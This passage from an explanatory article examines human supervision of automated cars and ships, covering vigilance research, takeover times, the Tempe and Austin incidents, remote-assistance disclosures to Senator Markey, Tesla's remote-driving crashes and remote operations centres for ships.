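Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or time on a simulator. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors were relying on skills from years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills. The officers who would supervise the first autonomous ships are now in a similar position, since they learned to navigate on ordinary ones.

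The paper argues from other people's studies, so it doesn't measure the size of these effects. Researchers still make the same argument about ships. In Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, Stig Ole Johnsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, observes that people have to step in when they are least engaged. The article's example of success is the 2009 landing of an airliner on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines. It attributes the landing to decades of work on training and cockpit design as well as to the pilots' skill. The landing is good evidence for training but weaker evidence about supervisors, because the pilots had just taken off and were already busy flying the aircraft.

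### Watching for something that rarely happens

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a rare signal. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth tested it in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force asked why radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. Participants sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step each second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double step, which happened twelve times every half-hour.

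| Half-hour | Share of double steps missed |
|---|---|
| First | 16% |
| Second | 26% |
| Third | 27% |
| Fourth | 28% |

Most of the decline came early, then performance levelled off. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work as showing that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The figures in the table are less drastic, with people still catching nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end of two hours, but missing more than a quarter is a lot for safety-critical work.

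It is hard to say whether a real supervisor would do better or worse. Mackworth's signals came every two and a half minutes on average, while an officer might wait months for a collision-avoidance system to make a serious mistake. But a ship heading for a ferry gives more clues than a pointer that moves slightly too far, and the officer has more than one chance to notice them.

Marine accident investigators have reached a similar view. According to Laursen (2026) in *Tech Talk*, the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch said in its July 2025 annual report that people don't make good monitors and will find other things to do if they are under-stimulated. The report followed several serious collisions between merchant ships, including one in which the *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate*. These ships had ordinary human watchkeepers, so the collisions are also a reason to want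 better automation.

Seafarers expect automation to make the problem worse. One respondent quoted in Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) thought crews would become less alert "because they expect the system to alert them about absolutely everything." Others wanted people to stay on board because they thought the sensors were unreliable and no plan could cover every event. Both opinions may be right, in which case a ship would need a supervisor who would do the job badly.

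Research on cars is less uniform. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that only some studies find that partly automated driving leaves drivers with an unsuitable mental workload.

### Seeing the hazard and not acting

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. One result is that a supervisor can look directly at a hazard and still leave the system to handle it.

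Trent Victor and colleagues, most of them at Volvo, published a test of this in 2018. In three experiments, 106 people drove on a test track in a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. They followed another vehicle for about 30 uneventful minutes before it moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, which the automation would not avoid. Some drivers had received reminders whenever they looked away or took their hands off the wheel. Some had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their responsibility.

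The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Victor's team concluded that attention also requires understanding the need to act. Half an hour of good driving had apparently given these drivers the wrong expectation, and the instructions had not corrected it.

Drivers on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them come to harm, and a rubbish bag doesn't look very dangerous, so the rate on a real road could be lower. It could also be higher, because owners may use a system for months rather than half an hour before it fails. Many owners also lack clear instructions. In a study of 103 Tesla users described by Mukherjee and colleagues, some knowingly got round the checks that their hands were on the wheel, and others used the system in unsafe conditions because they didn't understand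 its limits.

People can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. If the automation ran the plant better than the operators did, switching to manual added errors.

### Rebuilding the picture

Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver who has been reading a message has lost much of this awareness and needs time to regain it.

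In a 2017 experiment, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how much time people need to take in the traffic around them. Each of 34 people watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane road, seen from the driver's seat and lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the person placed cars on a plan of the road to show where the traffic had been, and indicated whether each car was going faster or slower than their own.

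People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. So it can take a driver about ten seconds to find out where the other cars are, and longer to judge how fast they are going.

The participants sat at a screen with nothing else to do, and they didn't have to drive afterwards. A driver may not need to know everything about their surroundings, since braking gently in a straight line requires less knowledge than changing lanes. But a driver who swerves after two seconds is probably moving into a lane whose traffic they have barely seen.

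### How long drivers take

Researchers usually stop measuring takeover time well before the driver fully understands the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. The usual thresholds are turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. At that point the driver has started to act but may not yet have avoided the hazard.

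The largest collection of such measurements is from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different experimental conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within studies indicated what makes the difference:

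| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, versus not | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, versus alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds longer |
| More time available, versus less | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Second takeover, versus first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Request by sound, versus by a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

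The figures for closed eyes and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a second takeover matters for real driving because participants in an experiment often know that the automation will hand over control at some point. A driver who has used a system for a year without incident may take over more slowly the first time than the experiments suggest.

A long takeover time doesn't always mean that drivers found it difficult to take over. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no reason to hurry, so it doesn't show how quickly they could have taken over.

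Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis found shorter takeover times in urgent situations and that traffic made them longer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, instead associates urgent requests with times 36.7% longer and heavier traffic with shorter ones. The two may have defined urgency differently, since a request can sound urgent when the situation isn't. Until researchers resolve this, an overall average is a poor guide to takeover times on any particular road.

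Almost all of these experiments used simulators. Liang and colleagues compare them with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, for which they calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. Simulators may make people slower, but the people in the real cars were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, which may explain more of the difference.

Average takeover times also hide slow drivers, because the distribution is right-skewed, with a minority taking much longer than the rest. If takeover times had a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and followed a log-normal distribution (a common shape for skewed data), about one driver in 20 would take more than 5.2 seconds and about one in 40 more than 6 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, so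 the average is least informative about the drivers who matter most for safety. They also point out that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 6 seconds to respond travels 180 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres, for a total of about 244 metres. An automated vehicle that relies on such a driver to stop for an obstacle must therefore detect the problem at least that far from the obstacle.

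Earlier reviews summarized by Zhang and colleagues suggested that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over, and that 10 seconds seems adequate. Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better when they have more time than they need, but worse when that time is unnecessarily long. A driver who receives a request well before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its particular driver will need and add a margin, which would require it to know what the driver is doing.

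All of this concerns takeovers that start with a request or an obvious event. When the machine fails without detecting the failure, as in Victor's experiment, the driver first has to realise that a takeover is needed.

### How long ships' officers take

People usually have more time to take over a ship than a road vehicle, but taking over can also take much longer. There is little evidence on this, and it is recent. Christensen and colleagues, who tested a vision-language model on a small research vessel, cite a study of highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. They also cite an experiment with remote operators in which the outcome depended on whether the operator had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

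In those studies the operator was already near the controls. A ship with a small crew might let its officers rest and call them when the system needs help, as many ships already do with engineers at night. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used ordinary ships as a stand-in to estimate how long such a takeover would take (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*). When a junior officer calls the master to the bridge, the master has to take over a ship that has been running without them, often without knowing why they were called.

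In the 2025 survey, 47 masters said how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their answers averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, with maximums of 10 and 30 minutes respectively. The answers had almost no correlation with experience.

The masters also described their most recent and most stressful calls. In the most recent, they took 3.2 minutes on average and had 10.3 minutes available. In the most stressful, they took 3.1 minutes but had only 8.1 available. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to the bridge whatever the reason for the call and find out how urgent it is when they get there.

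On these averages, a master has about five minutes left to act even in a stressful case. That is reassuring, but here too the averages hide bad combinations, such as a master who needs 10 minutes when only eight are available. The 47 respondents were also relying on memory, and they are a tiny share of the world's masters. Their times include the journey to the bridge. An operator already at a console ashore would not have to make that journey, but might have less feel for the ship.

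| Takeover | Time | Speed | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, average of the studies | 2.7 seconds | 30 m/s | 80 metres |
| Slow driver | 6 seconds | 30 m/s | 180 metres |
| Inland vessel | 20 seconds | 8 knots | 80 metres |
| Master, average emergency | 2.9 minutes | 15 knots | 0.7 nautical miles |
| Master, slower emergency | 5 minutes | 15 knots | 1.25 nautical miles |
| Master, slowest emergency answer | 10 minutes | 15 knots | 2.5 nautical miles |

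The speeds are illustrative. If another ship approaches head-on at the same 15 knots, the gap closes at 30 knots, so the ships come 2.5 nautical miles closer during a five-minute takeover. On a clear night in open water, a well-designed system could easily raise the alarm early enough. That would be much harder in a crowded strait, where a small boat may turn towards the ship from only a mile away.

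A person can also learn less from an alarm than from a colleague. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters rated the junior officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge equipment's messages and alarms, and 11 called them ineffective. If a ship has no officer on watch, the master has only the equipment's messages to rely on.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car had been approaching at about 44 mph with one safety driver at the wheel.

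The system's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when the car was about 110 metres away. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change erased its record of her movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

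Uber's design relied on the safety driver to deal with emergencies. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking at it. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg and braked after the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or at least slow down.

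A rough calculation supports them. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 57 metres to stop. The driver would have had to notice Herzberg by about halfway through the 110 metres, which seems possible on a lit road, though less certain at night than by day.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and prosecutors later charged her. The NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its safety drivers. Uber had originally put two people in each car but reduced this to one a few months before the crash. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

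The crash is an example of a machine and its supervisor each relying on the other. Removing the phone might not have prevented it, since some drivers in Victor's experiment crashed with their eyes on the road. Volvo's automatic emergency braking might have been more effective. Uber had switched it off while its own system was driving, but in Volvo's later simulations it prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

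Some safety drivers do not become complacent. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study of 26 safety drivers who had learned to brake, steer or take over early because they knew the software's weaknesses, often from talking to each other. A driver who sees the software fail every day has good reason to keep watching, but has less reason as the software improves.

### Austin, 2026

In Austin, the person involved did not have to watch for anything. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was a clear day. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB.

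Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the company's remote assistance staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB hasn't determined the cause. The agent may have misread the image, received a poor one or pressed the wrong button, and each possibility would call for a different remedy. The car directed the agent's attention to the right thing, so this was not a failure of vigilance in Mackworth's sense. But the agent had to work out what was happening on a distant street, with no prior knowledge of the scene, while the car waited for an answer.

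It is unclear whether the agent caused the violation or only failed to prevent it. The car stopped, as the law required, and moved off only after the agent replied, so it might have kept waiting without that reply. But it requested help because its software had low confidence, and in the autumn other Waymo cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on without an agent's answer, so this car might have done the same.

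The human drivers on the street did no better, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had people at the wheel. One wrong reply to a car's request for help also doesn't give an error rate. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, but calculating a rate would require knowing how often cars asked for help in those encounters and how many replies were wrong.

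NHTSA's recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles according to Reuters, may clarify whether remote agents contributed to the violations that followed Waymo's software correction. If they contributed to several, fixing the car's software will not be enough.

### When does a supervisor help?

The earlier test, which compared the accidents a supervisor prevents with those they cause, also works for single decisions, such as what to do at a stopped school bus. With new meanings for the letters, let *p* be the probability that the machine alone gets a case wrong, *r* the share of those errors that the supervisor rescues, and *e* the share of the machine's correct decisions that the supervisor spoils. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if

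*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *e*

The left side is the probability that the supervisor rescues a case, and the right side is the probability that they spoil one. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and *e* is 1 in 100,000:

| Machine's error rate, *p* | Errors per million without supervision | Rescued | Spoiled | Errors per million with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

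The same supervisor prevents 40% of the first machine's errors but increases the second machine's errors by 50%. The break-even point is close to *e*/*r*, or 1 in 50,000.

The calculation treats *r* as fixed, but the experiments suggest that it falls as the machine improves, because people see fewer failures and practise less. If *r* dropped to 0.05, the supervisor would do more harm than good even with the first machine, rescuing 5 cases per million and spoiling 10. This is Bainbridge's argument with numbers. Because *r* may fall, a company can't measure it on an early version of its software and assume that the figure still holds years later.

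Time also affects *r*, because a rescue counts only if it comes early enough. The same officer might have a high *r* in open water and a low one in a harbour. Having several ships to watch could lower *r* further, while a display that made the machine's mistakes easier to see could raise it.

The formula also counts all errors equally. An unnecessary stop may only delay the passengers, while a rescue may save a child's life. If each error the supervisor prevents would have done ten times as much harm as each one they add, supervision would be worthwhile even for the second machine, because 5 rescues would outweigh 10 spoiled cases. The added errors could also be the more harmful ones, for instance if a startled driver swerves into another lane.

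The calculation changes when a machine asks for help, because it then sends the person mainly difficult cases. Suppose a car would be wrong in 10% of the cases it asks about, and a remote agent corrects half of these errors but introduces errors in 1% of the other cases. Out of 1,000 requests, the agent would correct 50 errors and introduce 9. Remote assistance could therefore be well worth having even if agents sometimes make mistakes like the one in Austin. It wouldn't help when the car is wrong and doesn't ask.

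Both *r* and *e* are hard to measure. Victor's experiment implies an *r* of at most about 0.72 in one situation, and Waymo's simulations of its test drivers' takeovers imply about 0.6 for contacts in Arizona in 2019. Measuring *e* takes far more data if it is small. A company would need about 300,000 correct machine decisions, with none spoiled by the supervisor, to show with 95% confidence that *e* is below 1 in 100,000. This follows from the same reasoning that gives an upper limit on a fleet's death rate. The company would also have to establish what the machine would have done otherwise each time a supervisor stepped in.

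## Where should the supervisor be, and what should they be able to do?

A supervisor's location partly determines how many bad decisions they correct and how many good ones they spoil. Someone in the driver's seat sees the road through the windscreen and can brake at once, while someone in an office a thousand miles away sees camera images and may only be able to answer a question.

| Supervisor | What they see | What they can command | What a delay costs |
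|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, or a reduced crew on a ship | The road or sea itself, plus the system's displays | Everything | Only the person's own reaction time |
| Staff in a following car | The vehicle from behind and the traffic around it | Usually a stop | Reaction time plus a short radio delay |
| Remote assistance agent | Camera images and the vehicle's question | Answers, approvals and suggested paths | Waiting, or an answer that is out of date |
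| Remote driver | Camera images | Steering, speed and brakes | Distance travelled before a command takes effect |
| Operator in a ship's remote operations centre | Cameras, radar, charts and engine data | Anything from a new route to the rudder | Usually little, because ships respond slowly |

### On board or close behind

A safety driver has the best view and the most control. They can hear a siren, feel a tyre burst and take the wheel if every camera fails. They lose these advantages if they are watching a phone, as the safety driver was before the Tempe crash.

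Where a supervisor sits in the vehicle also affects what they can do. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, each car's safety monitor, an employee, sat in the front passenger seat, away from the steering wheel and pedals. In July 2025 one of these cars would not move forward, and the monitor had to ask a remote operator for help.

On a ship, a reduced crew can still repair a pump or fight a fire, but fewer people share the watch. Three officers who divide it equally each stand eight hours a day, while two each stand twelve. If an autonomous system covers the quietest eight hours with one officer on call, two officers need to stand only eight hours each. But the officer on call may need several minutes to reach the bridge and understand what is happening, as the masters in Wróbel's survey did.

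A supervisor can follow the vehicle in another car. Nuro did this when it first tested small driverless delivery vehicles in Arizona. At 25 mph, a car two seconds behind is about 22 metres back. Its crew can see the vehicle drift out of its lane, but the vehicle may block their view of a child who steps out in front of it. They can also walk up to a stuck vehicle and move it by hand. Each vehicle needs a second car and at least one more person, so this arrangement suits testing better than a commercial service.

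### One request for help, step by step

Much of what is publicly known about remote staff comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Aurora's remote staff can tell a truck how to deal with an unusual road closure, for example, but they cannot steer or brake it.

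Motional's letter describes a request in the most detail. Suppose one of its robotaxis meets unfamiliar traffic controls in a crowded pick-up area.

1. The car recognises that the situation is ambiguous and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends a request to Motional's centre in Las Vegas, with a description of the situation and a plan of its own.
3. An agent looks through the car's outside cameras and sensors. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blocked area.
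4. The car checks its surroundings again just before it moves.
5. If the path is clear, the car carries out the manoeuvre. If something is in the way, it stays where it is, whatever the agent suggested.
6. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

The agent influences where the car goes, but the onboard computer still closes the control loop, in Sheridan's sense. In remote driving, the loop runs through the communication link and the remote driver, so every correction has to wait for both.

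A request can take several exchanges to resolve. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

Waymo sends each car's request for help to any free agent with the right training, rather than having agents watch particular cars. The agent is usually free again within seconds. Some requests are only about whether the car is clean or empty, while others are for a path around an obstacle. Waymo says that its cars also send requests when they could confidently continue without help, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. This helps explain how about 70 agents could be enough for 3,000 cars, the figures Waymo (2026) gave in February.

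Remote staff also deal with the aftermath of crashes. After a Waymo car hit a girl in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan contacted the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Can the car reject bad advice?

The companies all told Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. The school-bus incident in Austin in January 2026 gives reason to doubt this, because an agent wrongly answered "No" and a Waymo car drove past the bus.

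The assurance and the incident are consistent if the car can check some kinds of advice better than others. When an agent suggests a path, the car can compare the path with what its sensors detect and reject it if it would hit a cyclist. In Austin, the car instead asked the agent whether the bus's signals were active, and the agent answered "No". Driving on then appeared legal, and nothing was in the car's way. To reject the answer, the car would have had to give its own uncertain reading more weight than the reply it had requested.

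A designer could let one agent's "Yes" keep the car waiting but require a second agent to confirm a "No". If each agent wrongly answered "No" once in 200 such cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 40,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because a blurred image could mislead both agents. The second check would also keep the car at the roadside for a few more seconds.

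### What the companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey sent the companies 14 questions about their remote staff on 3 February 2026. His office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on the letters and later correspondence. The Senate as a whole has not endorsed the findings.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way link delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
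| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but a trained agent can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Waymo makes an exception for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder on a fast road. The agent can make it move a short distance with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training.

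All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. Waymo called the number a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility argued that companies measure requests differently, so the figures could mislead.

The second argument has some merit, because a fleet that often sends requests to check whether its seats are clean could look more dependent on people than one that sends requests only at blocked junctions. But Markey had also asked what share of requests led a person to change the vehicle's driving plan, which would have excluded questions about seats. The companies kept that figure private too.

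Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6%, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. This is evidence of progress with obstacles, but the cars may not need less help overall. If they made 100 requests a day in both years, other requests would have risen from 10 a day to 94.

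The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent requests for help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Whether they would depends on when the car makes them. A car that stops safely before requesting help to get round a skip has done its own driving, even if this happens every day, and is far more autonomous than one that needs an answer once a year to avoid a collision. The frequency is still worth knowing because people outside the companies need it to estimate how often agents give wrong answers.

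The office also reported that Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold driving licences from there. The agent who gave the wrong answer to the car in Austin was in Michigan, which rules out one explanation the office asked about, that the agent was abroad. The office also asked about a slow link, but a delay of a few tenths of a second is an unlikely explanation because the car was already waiting when it sent its question.

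On 31 March, when the findings came out, Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations. He was also working on legislation to set standards for link delay, among other things, and to make companies report more (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### What a delay costs

Link delay, or latency, is the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the person. At 10 mph a vehicle covers about 4.5 metres a second, so it travels 1.3 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds.

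| Speed | Distance travelled in 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 metres |
| 10 mph | 1.3 metres |
| 30 mph | 4.0 metres |
| 67 mph (30 metres per second) | 9.0 metres |

A remote driver's response is delayed while the image travels to them and again while their command travels back. Motional's staff don't drive, but its figures of 300 and 80 milliseconds can illustrate the effect, and they add up to 0.38 seconds. Suppose a car is moving at 10 mph when a child appears 7 metres ahead. A driver on board who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops after 5.9 metres. A remote driver with the same reactions would need 7.6 metres to stop and would hit the child at about 6 mph.

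Delay also makes steering harder. A remote driver who turns the wheel sees no change at first and may turn it further. By the time the image moves, the car has turned too much, and the driver's correction may overshoot in the other direction. Irregular delays are particularly awkward because the driver can't learn how long to wait.

The senator's office cites 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, but still treats the companies' differing delays as a serious safety risk and suggests that May Mobility's worst case of half a second may be too slow for useful guidance.

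For remote assistance, the time the person takes to answer probably matters more than the network delay. Waymo says the average wait from request to answer, including network delay, is "a matter of seconds". If it is five seconds, a pedestrian can walk 7 metres in that time. Using an agent in the Philippines adds a tenth of a second, in which the pedestrian can walk another 14 centimetres. The car therefore has to check its surroundings again before it moves, wherever the agent is.

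Waymo and the office also disagree about whether distance causes the difference. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters much more than physical distance, because its Arizona and Michigan centres have the same delay although they are over 1,000 miles apart. The office replies that the slower link from the Philippines undermines this argument. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so 12,000 kilometres of cable would account for roughly 60 of the 100 extra milliseconds, and the network would account for the rest. The delay from distance has little effect when an agent only gives advice.

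### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla allows remote staff to take direct control of a car, which the other companies rule out. According to its letter to Markey, staff can first give advice, change the car's path, or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. They can take direct control only if all of that fails and the car is going no faster than 2 mph, and its software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for a first responder or employee to arrive.

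Tesla's reports to NHTSA include several crashes during such recoveries. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) described the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* added two from August.

| Date and place | What the car hit under remote control | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph |
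| January 2026, Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV, in a gap beside a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

The three most recent crashes caused only property damage. In Houston, Tesla's car had stopped on a dead-end road, and the operator was helping it leave when it went onto the grass and hit a stump. At 2 mph, the car would have moved less than 30 centimetres during a link delay of 0.3 seconds. Tesla described the stump as hidden, so the operator's view was probably a bigger problem than the delay. A low speed limit makes delay less important and collisions milder, but it doesn't improve the operator's view.

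Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true however good the operators were, because crash reports leave out interventions that went well. Tesla doesn't publish the total number of interventions, so the crash rate is unknown. Five crashes would be a rate of 1% if there were 500 interventions, but 0.01% if there were 50,000.

These five crashes make up 14% of the 36 robotaxi crash reports Tesla had filed by September. If remote operators drove 14% of the fleet's distance, their crash rate per mile would equal that of the rest of the service. Tesla says they drive only rarely and briefly, so their rate must be considerably higher. But they drive in places where the software could not continue, such as narrow alleys, where even a skilled driver on board might scrape a dumpster.

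Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, cites the operators' involvement to question Tesla's claim that its robotaxis are at Level 4. The crashes alone don't settle whether the claim is true, because a car that has safely stopped in a dead end may already have reached the lower-risk condition that Level 4 requires before anyone takes control. The claim would be hard to defend if operators had to take over to make the car safe.

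Tesla's silence about these crashes is harder to defend. Markey had asked each company to describe any crash in which remote assistance played a part. The first two crashes had already happened when Tesla replied on 26 March 2026, but it did not answer that question. They became public in May, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its reports to NHTSA. By then, Markey's staff had published their findings, in which they discuss Tesla's ability to drive its cars remotely but mention no resulting crashes.

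A lower speed limit would be a sensible compromise. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car hits a barricade with about 20 times as much energy at 9 mph as at 2 mph. Three of the five crashes happened at 2 mph or less. An operator limited to walking pace can still get a car out of most awkward places, though more slowly.

### Remote operations centres for ships

Ships need a wider range of remote commands than cars because their voyages last longer and they can't pull over. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes two ways of working in a remote operations centre: remote supervision, in which the ship navigates itself while the operator monitors it and intervenes when necessary, and remote control, in which the operator steers the ship in real time.

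Remote supervisors of ships do one of two quite different jobs. Some follow the navigational information and decide whether to take over, while others stand by until the ship signals that it needs help. The difference is similar to that between Level 2 and Level 3 drivers on the road.

An operator can give tactical commands as a middle option between watching a ship and steering it. These commands change the ship's goal but leave the rudder under automatic control. On the night passage described earlier, an operator ashore might spend most of the night in monitoring mode, with an alarm for any ship that will pass within a mile. When fishing boats gather ahead, the operator moves the next waypoint half a mile east, and the ship's navigation system calculates a route to it. Near the harbour, a small boat crosses unpredictably, and the operator takes direct control of the rudder and engines.

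A tactical command, such as moving a waypoint, suits a slow or unreliable link because it remains useful for several minutes, while a rudder command soon has to be followed by another. A tactical command also leaves the ship's own collision avoidance switched on, so the operator doesn't have to do everything at once. But the ship carries out the command with the same sensors and software as before, so a new waypoint won't help if the ship has failed to detect a boat on the way to it.

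Link delay is a smaller problem at sea than on the road. A signal through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second each way, so receiving an image and sending a command takes about half a second. A ship at 15 knots moves about 4 metres in that time, and a large ship needs far longer than that to begin turning. A bigger problem is that an operator ashore can't feel the hull vibrate or smell smoke. Designers try to compensate with night-vision cameras, microphones, laser scanners and virtual-reality displays, and some propose small drones that fly ahead of the ship. All of these give the operator more information, but a person can attend to only part of it.

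The centre can also be at sea. A definition from the IMO's earlier discussions, which the review quotes, includes a crewed vessel from which people operate an uncrewed one. A nearby vessel has a shorter radio link, and its crew might be able to board the uncrewed ship to put out a fire. But like a following car, it needs a second crew.

The review of 100 studies found that operators' unsafe actions cluster around handovers and emergencies. It applies the idea of an unsafe command, from the hazard analysis method STPA, to people. For example, an operator may press the button for direct control while the link is poor. If the ship releases the rudder but the operator's console doesn't connect, nobody is steering, and at 15 knots the ship would travel about 460 metres in a minute. A safer design would keep the ship steering itself until the operator had moved the rudder and the ship had confirmed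 it.

The best-known ship of this kind is the *Yara Birkeland*, a small container ship that carries fertiliser along a short stretch of the Norwegian coast. It entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board, although Zhang and colleagues call it the world's first fully electric autonomous container ship. Its owner planned to move the crew's work ashore in stages. This is a cautious way to start, because people on board can correct the mistakes of both the software and the operators ashore. But because the ship had a crew, its early voyages are not evidence of how safely it would sail with only a remote centre.

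### Why this manoeuvre and not that one?

Wherever supervisors sit, they have to judge the machine's plan before they can correct it. If their screen shows only the planned route, they have to guess why the machine chose it. Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what the system has detected and what it is doing, and explainable if it also gives the reasons.

A contrastive explanation compares the proposed manoeuvre with one the supervisor might have expected, and shows why the system chose the proposed one instead. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built such explanations for a planner that, like the one described earlier, picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total penalty.

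This planner's total is the sum of seven separate penalties. The method subtracts the penalties of the proposed manoeuvre from those of an alternative, one by one, and reports the largest saving. Formally, it picks the component *f* for which

*f*(alternative) − *f*(proposal)

is largest. Here is an example with invented penalties, grouped into three rows, for a ship that meets another head-on:

| Penalty | Proposal: turn to starboard | Keep the original route | Turn to port |
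|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 5 | 90 | 10 |
| Breach of the rules | 0 | 10 | 40 |
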